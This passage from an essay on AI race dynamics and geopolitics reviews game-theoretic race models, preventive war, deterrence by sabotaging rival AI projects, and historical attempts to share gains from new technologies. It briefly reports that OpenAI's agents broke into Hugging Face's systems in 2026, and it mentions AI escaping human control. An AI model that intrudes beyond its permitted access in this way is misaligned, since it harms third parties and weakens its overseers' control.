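People can expect growth and still assume that someone else's gain will be their loss. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed about 20,400 US residents on how strongly they held this zero-sum view and on four generations of their family history. Those who held it more strongly were more likely to favour redistribution and affirmative action, but also tighter limits on immigration, so the view isn't confined to one political party.

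Zero-sum thinking was less common among people whose families had moved up economically or had immigrated to the United States, and more common among those whose ancestors had been enslaved. In international survey data, people who had lived through faster economic growth in their first twenty years were less inclined to believe that people get rich only at others' expense and more inclined to believe that wealth can grow enough for everyone.

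These are associations, and the survey asked Americans about domestic policy, not war. But if the pattern extends to officials, a forecast of abundance may do little to change how they see a rival, because the growth that shaped their outlook happened when they were young. A fifty-five-year-old minister would judge the prospect of thousandfold growth with attitudes formed more than thirty years earlier. Rapid growth could eventually produce more trusting leaders, but they would take office long after others had decided how to share the gains.

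## What do forecasts and public knowledge do to deterrence and racing?

Forecasts about AI often reach governments in a bundle. One speech may promise that AI will make everyone rich, warn that a rival is about to take the lead, and add that hurrying could end in disaster. Each of these claims can calm a government or provoke it:

| What people forecast | How it can calm rivals | How it can provoke them |
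|---|---|---|
| Gains large enough to share | Seizing more adds little to a fair share | A state that expects to be left out has more to fight for |
| A rival's coming strength | A state that is far behind stops racing | A state that is slightly behind takes risks, or attacks while it can |
| Danger from the race itself | Both sides prefer to go slowly | A state that thinks only its rival is careless hurries to finish first |

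Better knowledge is therefore not always safer. Game theorists have studied this most closely in models of races to build a new technology.

### Knowing how close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

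If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With enmity e, winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected benefit of the cut is ε × se/μ. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and with n teams the expected loss from this is ε/n. The benefit and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

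A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, because a large lead lets it be careful and still win. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
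|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 percent | 23 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety is worth it. Whether openness is better than secrecy depends on enmity and on how much capability matters (μ). Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when both are low and to keep it private when both are high, though they note that secrecy also makes trust harder to build. Ignorance protects less when more teams compete. With full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero for two ignorant teams and 60 percent for five.

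Expected abundance enters this model through e. Suppose that the winner of a safe race takes 90 percent of the new total and the loser 10 percent, while a disaster leaves both with today's holdings. Under logarithmic utility, e is 0.76 with tenfold growth and 0.29 with thousandfold growth. If both capabilities are public and μ is 1, moving from tenfold to thousandfold growth lowers the chance of disaster from 57 to 26 percent. With growth of only 50 percent, the loser would be poorer than it is today, so it would prefer the disaster.

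This supports Drexler's argument in a setting where rivals can't make any agreement. A one-in-four chance of disaster is still appalling, though. Abundance also matters less if the disaster would kill everyone, because losing to a rival then looks mild by comparison, and e is low whatever the states expect about growth.

The team with the highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]. The constant m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99 percent chance when m is 10.

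A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, since cutting safety is more likely to change who wins. Publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they turn out to be close. In one illustration with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

The danger also grows if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, because each state gets the full advantage of its own haste but causes only part of the risk. When nobody knows either state's capability, e is 0.9 and both states' experiments matter equally, each state chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than if only the winner's experiments mattered, provided that neither was completely safe to begin with.

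Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. The launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States put up its own satellite within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs without starting a race. Argentina and Brazil could see how far behind the nuclear powers they were and chose not to compete.

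The cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it, because four chosen examples could illustrate many theories. The false forecast also can explain only the start of the missile build-up, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, years after it had discovered that it was ahead.

The model helps with a disagreement in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states could badly misjudge each other, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the problem, because competitors are already neglecting safety to keep up. Kreps is more likely to be right if one side has a large lead or luck decides much of the outcome, and Brundage if the race is close and a small lead is enough to win.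 Spying would tend to keep the race close, because a state that falls behind can catch up by stealing its rival's methods.

### When a rival can attack

States in these models can choose how fast to race, but they cannot attack each other. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a state that can invest in a weapon and a rival that can start a preventive war to stop it. Earlier theories mostly took shifts in power as given, but Debs and Monteiro point out that governments usually cause large, rapid shifts by choosing to invest in weapons. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of war deters the investment and peace survives. If the investment might stay hidden, the state may be tempted to complete the weapon in secret, and its rival may attack on suspicion alone.

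Suppose a state would lose 60 if its rival completed a secret weapon, and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It should attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the weapon programme exists. If better technology reduces the loss from attacking to 6, the threshold falls to one in ten, and most states attacked on such weak evidence would have had no programme. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to eliminate weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

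*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a post summarising a December 2025 paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about visibility. It assumes that AI will automate AI research, so the leader's advantage will keep growing until the leader can overpower everyone else. If progress is highly visible or predictable, the states behind will realise that waiting weakens their position and will probably attack the leader's research programme, which could start a very destructive war between superpowers. If nobody attacks, the programme eventually either gives its owner dominance or escapes human control. Smaller countries can do little except ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, which the post calls a "Vassal's Wager".

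The two accounts differ over whether the leader would stop. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state has no reason to invest if it knows its rival can see the investment and would attack. In the AI scenario, the superpowers keep racing because the prize is so large and they have no agreement to limit the race, so seeing the leader's progress only helps the laggard decide when to strike. Inspection can therefore prevent an attack if the leader is willing to stop, but it could hasten one if the leader isn't.

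Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a rival's estimate of when a weapon will be ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. A government that thinks a rival is ten years from a decisive AI system can wait for better evidence before deciding whether to attack, but not if it thinks the system will be ready next month.

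*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could destroy a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. On this last point, the paper cites a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack.

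These reasons weaken as belief in superintelligence grows. Rendall and colleagues think that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would aggravate a dispute over the island that could already lead to war. Disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

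In his chapter in the RAND collection, Karl Mueller adds that what leaders believe about the technology matters more than what it can do. Fear that AI was about to disarm a nuclear power could provoke an attack, even if AI could never do so. He proposes that states avert attacks by protecting their AI facilities, threatening retaliation, or reassuring rivals with information and shared technology. Threats of retaliation are least credible against covert sabotage, because the victim may not be able to prove who did it.

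### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to create stability. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to build an AI that could give it dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would foresee this, so none would try. The threatened attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres.

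*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this as a default that states might reach without designing it. It lists precedents, including the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and the US–Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can disrupt it.

Expected abundance would make both requirements easier to meet, because even a small chance of being stopped deters a state that has little to gain from domination. If a rival had a 70 percent chance of noticing an attempt and a 70 percent chance of wrecking any attempt it noticed, it would stop 49 percent of attempts. That would be more than enough to deter a state with Drexler's payoffs, but not quite enough if domination were worth twice as much as cooperation.

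The arrangement may not last as the technology improves. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to a race because it slows both sides down. But they warn that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A threat to disable some computers is believable partly because it is modest, but few governments would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres until an attack was imminent.

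Deterrence also depends on both governments expecting the same thing from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a volatile mix of people who see the race as winner-take-all and people who see AI as an ordinary technology with ordinary economic benefits. A government that held the second view would have little reason to threaten its rival's project, and the rival might build a great deal before any threat came. If the sceptical government then changed its mind, it would face an advanced project with no established limits and have very little time to negotiate any.

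Another difficulty for Drexler is that MAIM works by keeping AI below the level where it becomes dangerous, which may well be below the level that brings abundance. Two states that expected thousandfold growth would both forgo enormous gains if they sabotaged each other's AI permanently. They would have good reason to look for a way to continue AI development together, but each might also suspect the other of negotiating to gain time.

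### Does uncertainty make rivals careful?

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that nobody can know who would win such a race, and that this lasting uncertainty gives every power a reason to prefer cooperation. The race models partly support his argument. In these models, states cut safety least when they don't know their own position, or when luck matters so much that a small lead is worth little.

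A state would have to be 92 percent confident of winning before it gambled an equal share of a thousandfold expansion on seizing a larger one. Hardly anyone could be that confident about a conflict between AI systems that don't exist yet. Uncertainty about the odds themselves gives the state no further reason for restraint, at least under standard theory. If it thinks its chance is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, it should act as if the chance were 50 percent.

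But the uncertainty Drexler describes restrains only rivals who have a fair offer. It encourages those who don't, because it raises an underdog's estimate of its chances as well as lowering a favourite's. A state that expects only a thousandth of the new total needs just a 9 percent chance of success to prefer a grab. If its generals were sure the chance was 2 percent, it would accept its small share. If nobody knows how AI will change warfare, they may put the chance at 20 percent, and the state should then gamble.

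*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that enmity matters in a similar way. It models when states will deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap between the two sides makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high.

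Each side may also interpret the same uncertainty in its own favour. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of their abilities are often inaccurate. A state could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks, so both sides might expect to win. Drexler accepts part of this, writing that what one side considers reasonable hedging may look like aggression to another, and that even officials within one government have different ideas about what is uncertain.

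The uncertainty might not last either. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, when scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would take. The United States greatly expanded the work and tested the bomb in 1945, even though Edward Teller and others had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown this to be very unlikely, but some scientists were still uneasy.

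Uncertainty about Germany had helped start that project. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. Better information about the technology sped up this race, though knowing more about the rival would have slowed it.

### Two forecasts before the First World War

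Jervis says European leaders failed to see in 1914 how strong defence was, but the Polish banker Ivan Bloch had already explained it to them in *The Future of War* (1898). Bloch argued that rapid-firing rifles and smokeless powder would make it nearly suicidal to attack across open ground. He predicted that armies would dig in, making the spade "as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle", and that the war would last for years and end in hunger, bankruptcy and revolution.

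Tsar Nicholas II received Bloch and called a peace conference, which met at The Hague in 1899. Bloch attended as an unofficial lobbyist. Historians disagree about how much he influenced the Tsar, whose ministers also worried that Russia couldn't afford to match Austria's new artillery. The conference created a court of arbitration and banned a few weapons, including expanding bullets, but did not limit the size of armies.

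Soldiers drew different conclusions from the same facts. The historian Michael Howard, in *Men against Fire* (1984), shows that many officers knew how deadly the new weapons were. But they had seen Japanese infantry take Russian trenches in 1904 and 1905 despite terrible losses, and decided that an attack could succeed if the troops had enough spirit. Alfred von Schlieffen, the retired chief of the German general staff, wrote in 1909 that modern economies could not survive a long war. He took this as a reason to win quickly, so the forecast that Bloch had hoped would make war unthinkable instead made a rapid attack seem more necessary.

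In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest no longer made a nation richer, because wealth now depended on credit and trade that an invader would destroy. If German soldiers looted the Bank of England, he wrote, the panic would ruin German banks too. The book sold about two million copies, and admirers founded clubs to discuss it. Lord Esher, a member of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, lectured to military audiences on its ideas.

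Angell had argued only that war was futile, but many readers thought he had shown it was impossible. The First World War proved him largely right about the cost, but his argument had reached the British middle class and businessmen far more than the people who made the decisions in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg. It also addressed the hope of economic gain from conquest, which mattered little to some of them. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and had better come soon. Russia was rearming, and by 1914 German planners expected it to be too strong to beat after about 1917.

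European leaders had forecasts of mutual gain, shared ruin and a rival's growing strength at the same time. Historians still argue over how far preventive thinking caused the war, but the forecast about Russia had a clear advantage over the others because it gave the general staff a date and a plan. Angell's forecast gave officers a reason not to seek the gains of conquest, but it did little to help them avoid being conquered. Drexler's argument that abundance does not address security also applies to Angell's forecast.

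### Talk of a race

A forecast about a rival can help bring about what it predicts. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote this recommendation and President Trump's claim, reported in September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They say China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race may persuade Chinese leaders that they need to join one.

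Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge who studies technological risk, calls the race between the two countries a dangerous fiction. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that the language of a race could do harm even if no race existed, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes rivals less willing to talk. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two real races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He thinks only money and physical limits constrain either race, and he finds little sign of an arms control agreement.

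They may be describing different things. American and Chinese firms are plainly competing to build better models, but a state can compete for customers without trying to build a system that would let it dominate the world. The early stages of both kinds of competition look much alike from outside, since both involve large data centres and heavy spending on chips. A government that already believes it is in a race for dominance will take the data centres and spending as evidence of one.

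*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The main reason to race is that the winner could gain overwhelming power, but if that is true, rivals have just as strong a reason to stop the leader by force. A politician who tells voters that the first country to build superintelligence will rule everyone else is also telling foreign governments.

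### Making the danger common knowledge

Expected abundance and fear of the race can reinforce each other. Suppose a state can go slowly and share a thousandfold larger total equally with its rival, or race while the rival goes slowly and try to take 90 percent. A disaster would leave it with what it has now. Under logarithmic utility, it should not race if doing so brings more than an 8 percent chance of disaster. If the total would grow by only 50 percent, it would accept up to a 59 percent chance.

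This restraint depends on what each state expects its rival to do. Suppose that a state racing alone always wins and has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, that two racing states have even odds of winning, and that the loser gets a tenth of the total. If one state races, the other does better by racing too, unless that would raise the chance of disaster above 25 percent. Both states would rather go slowly together, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each government would have to understand the danger and be confident that the other does too.

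In *AI Takeoff and Nuclear War* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on AI and long-term risk, argues for spreading such confidence. He describes two ways rapid AI progress could lead to war: there may be no peaceful outcome that every power prefers to fighting, or there may be one that leaders fail to find. He thinks the second problem is easier to work on. Leaders who misunderstand the situation may hold out for terms they wrongly consider fair, or distrust an unfamiliar arrangement until it is too late. He therefore recommends research and publicity to make the basic strategic situation common knowledge among decision-makers, so that each knows the others understand it too.

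Common knowledge would help far less with the first problem. If a declining state really does better by fighting, explaining this more clearly only removes any doubt. Cotton-Barratt wants governments to share a broad understanding of the risks and possible benefits. That is safer to publish than the exact capabilities of each country's best system, which could show two close rivals how little safety they would have to sacrifice to win.

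Experts also disagree about the danger itself. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Governments on either side can therefore find reputable scientists who support the view they already hold. Accidents may be more persuasive than surveys. Rendall and colleagues point to one from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

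On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

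Before these public statements, each company could suspect that its competitors thought the danger was exaggerated. Afterwards, the heads of several leading companies knew that the others had publicly acknowledged the danger and that everyone else had heard them. But it is easy to agree that everyone should slow down, and a company that planned to keep racing would benefit from saying the same. Outside evaluators could make the statements more informative, since they would see some of what a company was doing. Altman and Amodei both run American companies, though, and a promise between them gives Beijing little reason to believe that the United States will slow down.

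## Can a promise to share future gains be made credible?

Unlike a promise to slow down, which applies while rivals can still respond if someone breaks it, a promise to share the gains must be kept after the race, when the winner may no longer need anyone's goodwill. The side that expects to control the technology therefore has an incentive to promise a share now and keep everything later. A rising state cannot secure peace by promising future restraint for the same reason.

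### What it costs to keep the promise

Abundance does make the promise cheaper to keep. Suppose the total grows from 1 to 1,000, and the winner could keep all of it but has promised part to the loser. If the winner breaks the promise, there is some chance that others will punish it so severely that it falls back to the 0.5 it holds today. Under logarithmic utility, even a small chance of that is enough to keep it honest. The last column shows, from the earlier calculation, the chance of success above which the loser should try to seize 90 percent instead:

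| Share promised to the loser | Chance of ruin that keeps the winner honest | Chance of success that justifies a grab |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 9 percent | 92 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.4 percent | 71 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.13 percent | 40 percent |

If the winner values resources linearly, it has reason to keep its promise only if breaking it carries a chance of ruin about as large as the share it promised. A promise to share 1 percent of the gains is the easiest to believe, but it does the least to discourage a grab. Something like a tenth may be a sensible compromise.

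But once the winner is far enough ahead, the chance of ruin may be zero, and then even the 1 percent depends on the winner's generosity. A deposit made today can't solve this, because everything the winner owns now is worth 0.5, while breaking a promise to share half would save it 500. Whatever enforces the promise must either grow with the prize or remain effective after the winner has pulled ahead.

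### What could hold a winner to its word

Rivals could give each other stakes in their leading AI companies in advance. If each state already owned a tenth of the other's companies, the loser would get richer along with the winner, without relying on the winner to choose to pay it later. But the loser would still depend on the winner's courts to protect its shares, and governments can block foreign owners from their assets. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A rival would be safer holding data centres and copies of the best models on its own soil, though it could also use them to build weapons, which the stronger side fears.

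It is also unclear which assets would be worth having. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom was confident of predicting how AI will change relations between states. One open question it lists is whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. If it does, a share of the world's data centres would be valuable. If cheap models turn out to need few chips, that share might be worth very little.

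Joint control of an input works differently, because it lets others cut off the winner's supply. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no single country can concentrate power, but this would not reassure China. Joint control also matters only while the winner needs the input, and an AI that could do a century of research in a decade might well find a way to make chips at home.

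In a staged exchange, each transfer depends on the previous one. Suppose a leader gives its rival gains worth 30 each year and receives materials and restraint worth 50 in return. Stopping would save the leader 30 but lose it 50, so it keeps sharing. Once it can make the materials itself, and the rival's cooperation is worth only 20, it stops. Explosive growth makes this problem worse because most of the gain comes at the end. If the total grows from 1 to 1,000 in three tenfold steps, the last step brings 900 of the 999 units gained. Earlier transfers are then weak evidence that the leader will make the last and largest one.

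Outside inspectors can check whether the winner has paid what it owes. If the winner promised a tenth of its gains, the loser knows what it received but not whether that was a tenth, so someone has to measure the gains. The winner could understate them, as companies already do by moving profits between countries. A promise of fixed quantities, such as a certain number of power stations, would be easier to check but wouldn't grow with the gains. And if inspectors find that the winner has cheated, someone still has to punish it.

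Most existing commitments hold because breaking them can be punished. Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that states mostly keep their word because they will meet again and the victim can retaliate, and that an actor far enough ahead could prevent retaliation. A state that had fallen behind might still be able to retaliate if it had nuclear weapons, but Pruet and colleagues describe how AI could change that. Missile submarines deter attack because they are hard to find. In their example, if AI made undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030, then before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond what anyone had expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

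Cotton-Barratt suggests that AI might eventually provide a new way to make commitments. If rivals both understood an AI system, they could give it the authority to judge disputes and enforce a treaty. He says the world is a long way from being able to trust such a system. The winner would also have to submit to the system's judgments, so the states would need to set up the arrangement before anyone could override it.

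He also wants agreements to share power, not only benefits, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. Sharing power would also help with enforcement, because a state with a real veto over how others use the technology doesn't have to trust them to be generous. But a state that expects to win will be more reluctant to grant a veto than anything else.

### Atomic energy in 1946

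In the summer of 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, about nine of them, and many people expected atomic energy to provide cheap power. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, with the plants spread among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the seizure would clearly warn the others, and they would have comparable plants. Countries would therefore share control of a key input and hold stakes in atomic energy before it made anyone rich.

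Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, with controls to follow.

Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Soviet leaders also expected the Americans and their allies to outvote them on the proposed international authority. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted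 any version of international control.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to catch up, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States therefore bargained as if its lead would last much longer than it did, which may have made it less willing to offer terms a rival could accept.

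A more modest exchange won wide acceptance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to get them in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty also promises them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which enthusiasts hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. That promise has been easy to keep because the explosions proved to have little practical use.

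### The Moon and the seabed

The United States and the Soviet Union each landed a robot on the Moon in 1966, and neither could be certain of getting people there first. They negotiated the Outer Space Treaty the same year and signed it in January 1967. The treaty bars states from claiming territory in space or putting nuclear weapons in orbit. It also requires them to explore space for the benefit of all countries, but has no formula for how much anyone must share. They gave up little by accepting these terms. Each could already hit the other with missiles, without putting bombs in orbit, and a contest for lunar territory would have been expensive.

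The Moon Agreement of 1979 commits its members to set up a system for sharing the proceeds of space mining once such mining is about to become feasible, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined. In 2015, when American companies hoped to mine asteroids, Congress gave them ownership of whatever they extracted. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters of these laws argue that owning ore is different from claiming the ground it came from. States have kept to the Outer Space Treaty's ban on territorial claims, but none has yet had to share profits under the treaty's duty to benefit all countries.

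Negotiators came much closer to binding future winners to share their gains in the case of deep-sea mining. In the 1960s many experts believed that companies would soon collect vast quantities of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the deep seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind. He thought an international agency might earn about $6 billion a year from its resources by the mid-1970s.

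The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 turned this into detailed rules. An International Seabed Authority would license mining, share the proceeds and run its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted a site had to mark out two areas of equal estimated value, and the Authority would choose one to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Since the company didn't know which area it would keep, it had no reason to make one better than the other. Companies also had to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if it could not buy equivalent technology elsewhere.

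The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign. President Reagan objected to the technology transfers, the limits on production, and a procedure that could change the mining rules without American consent. The disagreement fairly closely followed the divide between countries with companies able to mine, which could already see that they would be paying, and developing countries, which could see they would be receiving.

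Metal prices then fell, and by the early 1990s nobody expected large-scale seabed mining soon. A 1994 agreement removed the compulsory technology transfers, the production limits and the requirement that governments finance the Enterprise's first mine. Most industrial countries then joined, though the US Senate never approved the treaty. Developing countries gave up substantial formal claims, but the gains they had hoped to share now looked small and distant.

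The rule about reserving sites survived, and Nauru later sponsored a contractor owned by a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, on a reserved site. In April 2025, with demand for battery metals rising, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed licences under a 1980 American law. Within days, the company applied for a permit covering the same site. Transferring a stake in advance had protected that stake only as long as everyone went through the Authority.

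The convention also sets a precise payment formula for a different area of the seabed, the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its shelf there must begin paying the Authority in the sixth year of production. The rate starts at 1 percent of the value produced and rises by one percentage point a year to 7 percent. States accepted this in exchange for recognition of their rights over the outer shelf. They gained these valuable rights at once and agreed to pay only if production succeeded.

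### Reagan's missile shield

Reagan was much more willing to share missile defence than seabed technology. In 1983 he announced research into a shield that he hoped would make nuclear missiles useless, and he later offered to share it with the Soviet Union. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he proposed that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles over ten years, after which both would be free to deploy defences and the United States would share its own.

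Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or milking machines. He wanted research on the shield kept in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed. By most accounts Reagan meant what he said, but many of his own officials thought sharing was impractical, since a country that knew exactly how the shield worked would know how to defeat it. Reagan also could not bind his successors, who would have had to keep the promise.

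In 1987 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on settling the dispute over the missile shield before any other agreement, partly because its scientists believed that decoys could defeat such a system cheaply. These lower expectations of the shield made it easier to agree on existing weapons, and that December the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to explore a joint missile defence system. The idea faded under the next administration, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty that restricted missile defences so that it could build its own.

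### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Under logarithmic utility, as in the case of the declining state, an even chance of getting 90 percent or 10 percent of the future total is worth the same as a guaranteed 30 percent. Two states at even odds would therefore both accept a wide range of splits, and an equal split is the obvious one. If one state's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, it will want at least 72 percent of the total, while its rival should accept anything above about 12 percent. A deal is still possible, but it would be much less equal.

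Uncertainty helps only if both sides roughly agree on the odds. If each put its own chance of winning at 80 percent, each would demand at least 58 percent of the gains, and no split could satisfy both. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If American leaders put their chance at 90 percent and Chinese leaders thought the race was even, they would demand at least 72 and 30 percent, or 102 percent in total.

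*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after the arrival of very advanced AI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The historical cases mostly fit that view. States accepted the Outer Space Treaty while it was still unclear who would win the space race, and would-be miners objected to the seabed rules once they knew they would be the ones mining. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of how much states had to give up, because the space treaty also required far less of them. And once the winner is known, the earlier uncertainty gives it no reason to keep its promise. A state that accepted an equal split when its odds of winning were even, and then won, could raise its share from 50 to 90 percent by breaking the agreement.

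### Promises about AI profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustration, a company gives away nothing from the part of its profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and a company made $2 trillion, it would give away $209 billion, about a tenth of its profit.

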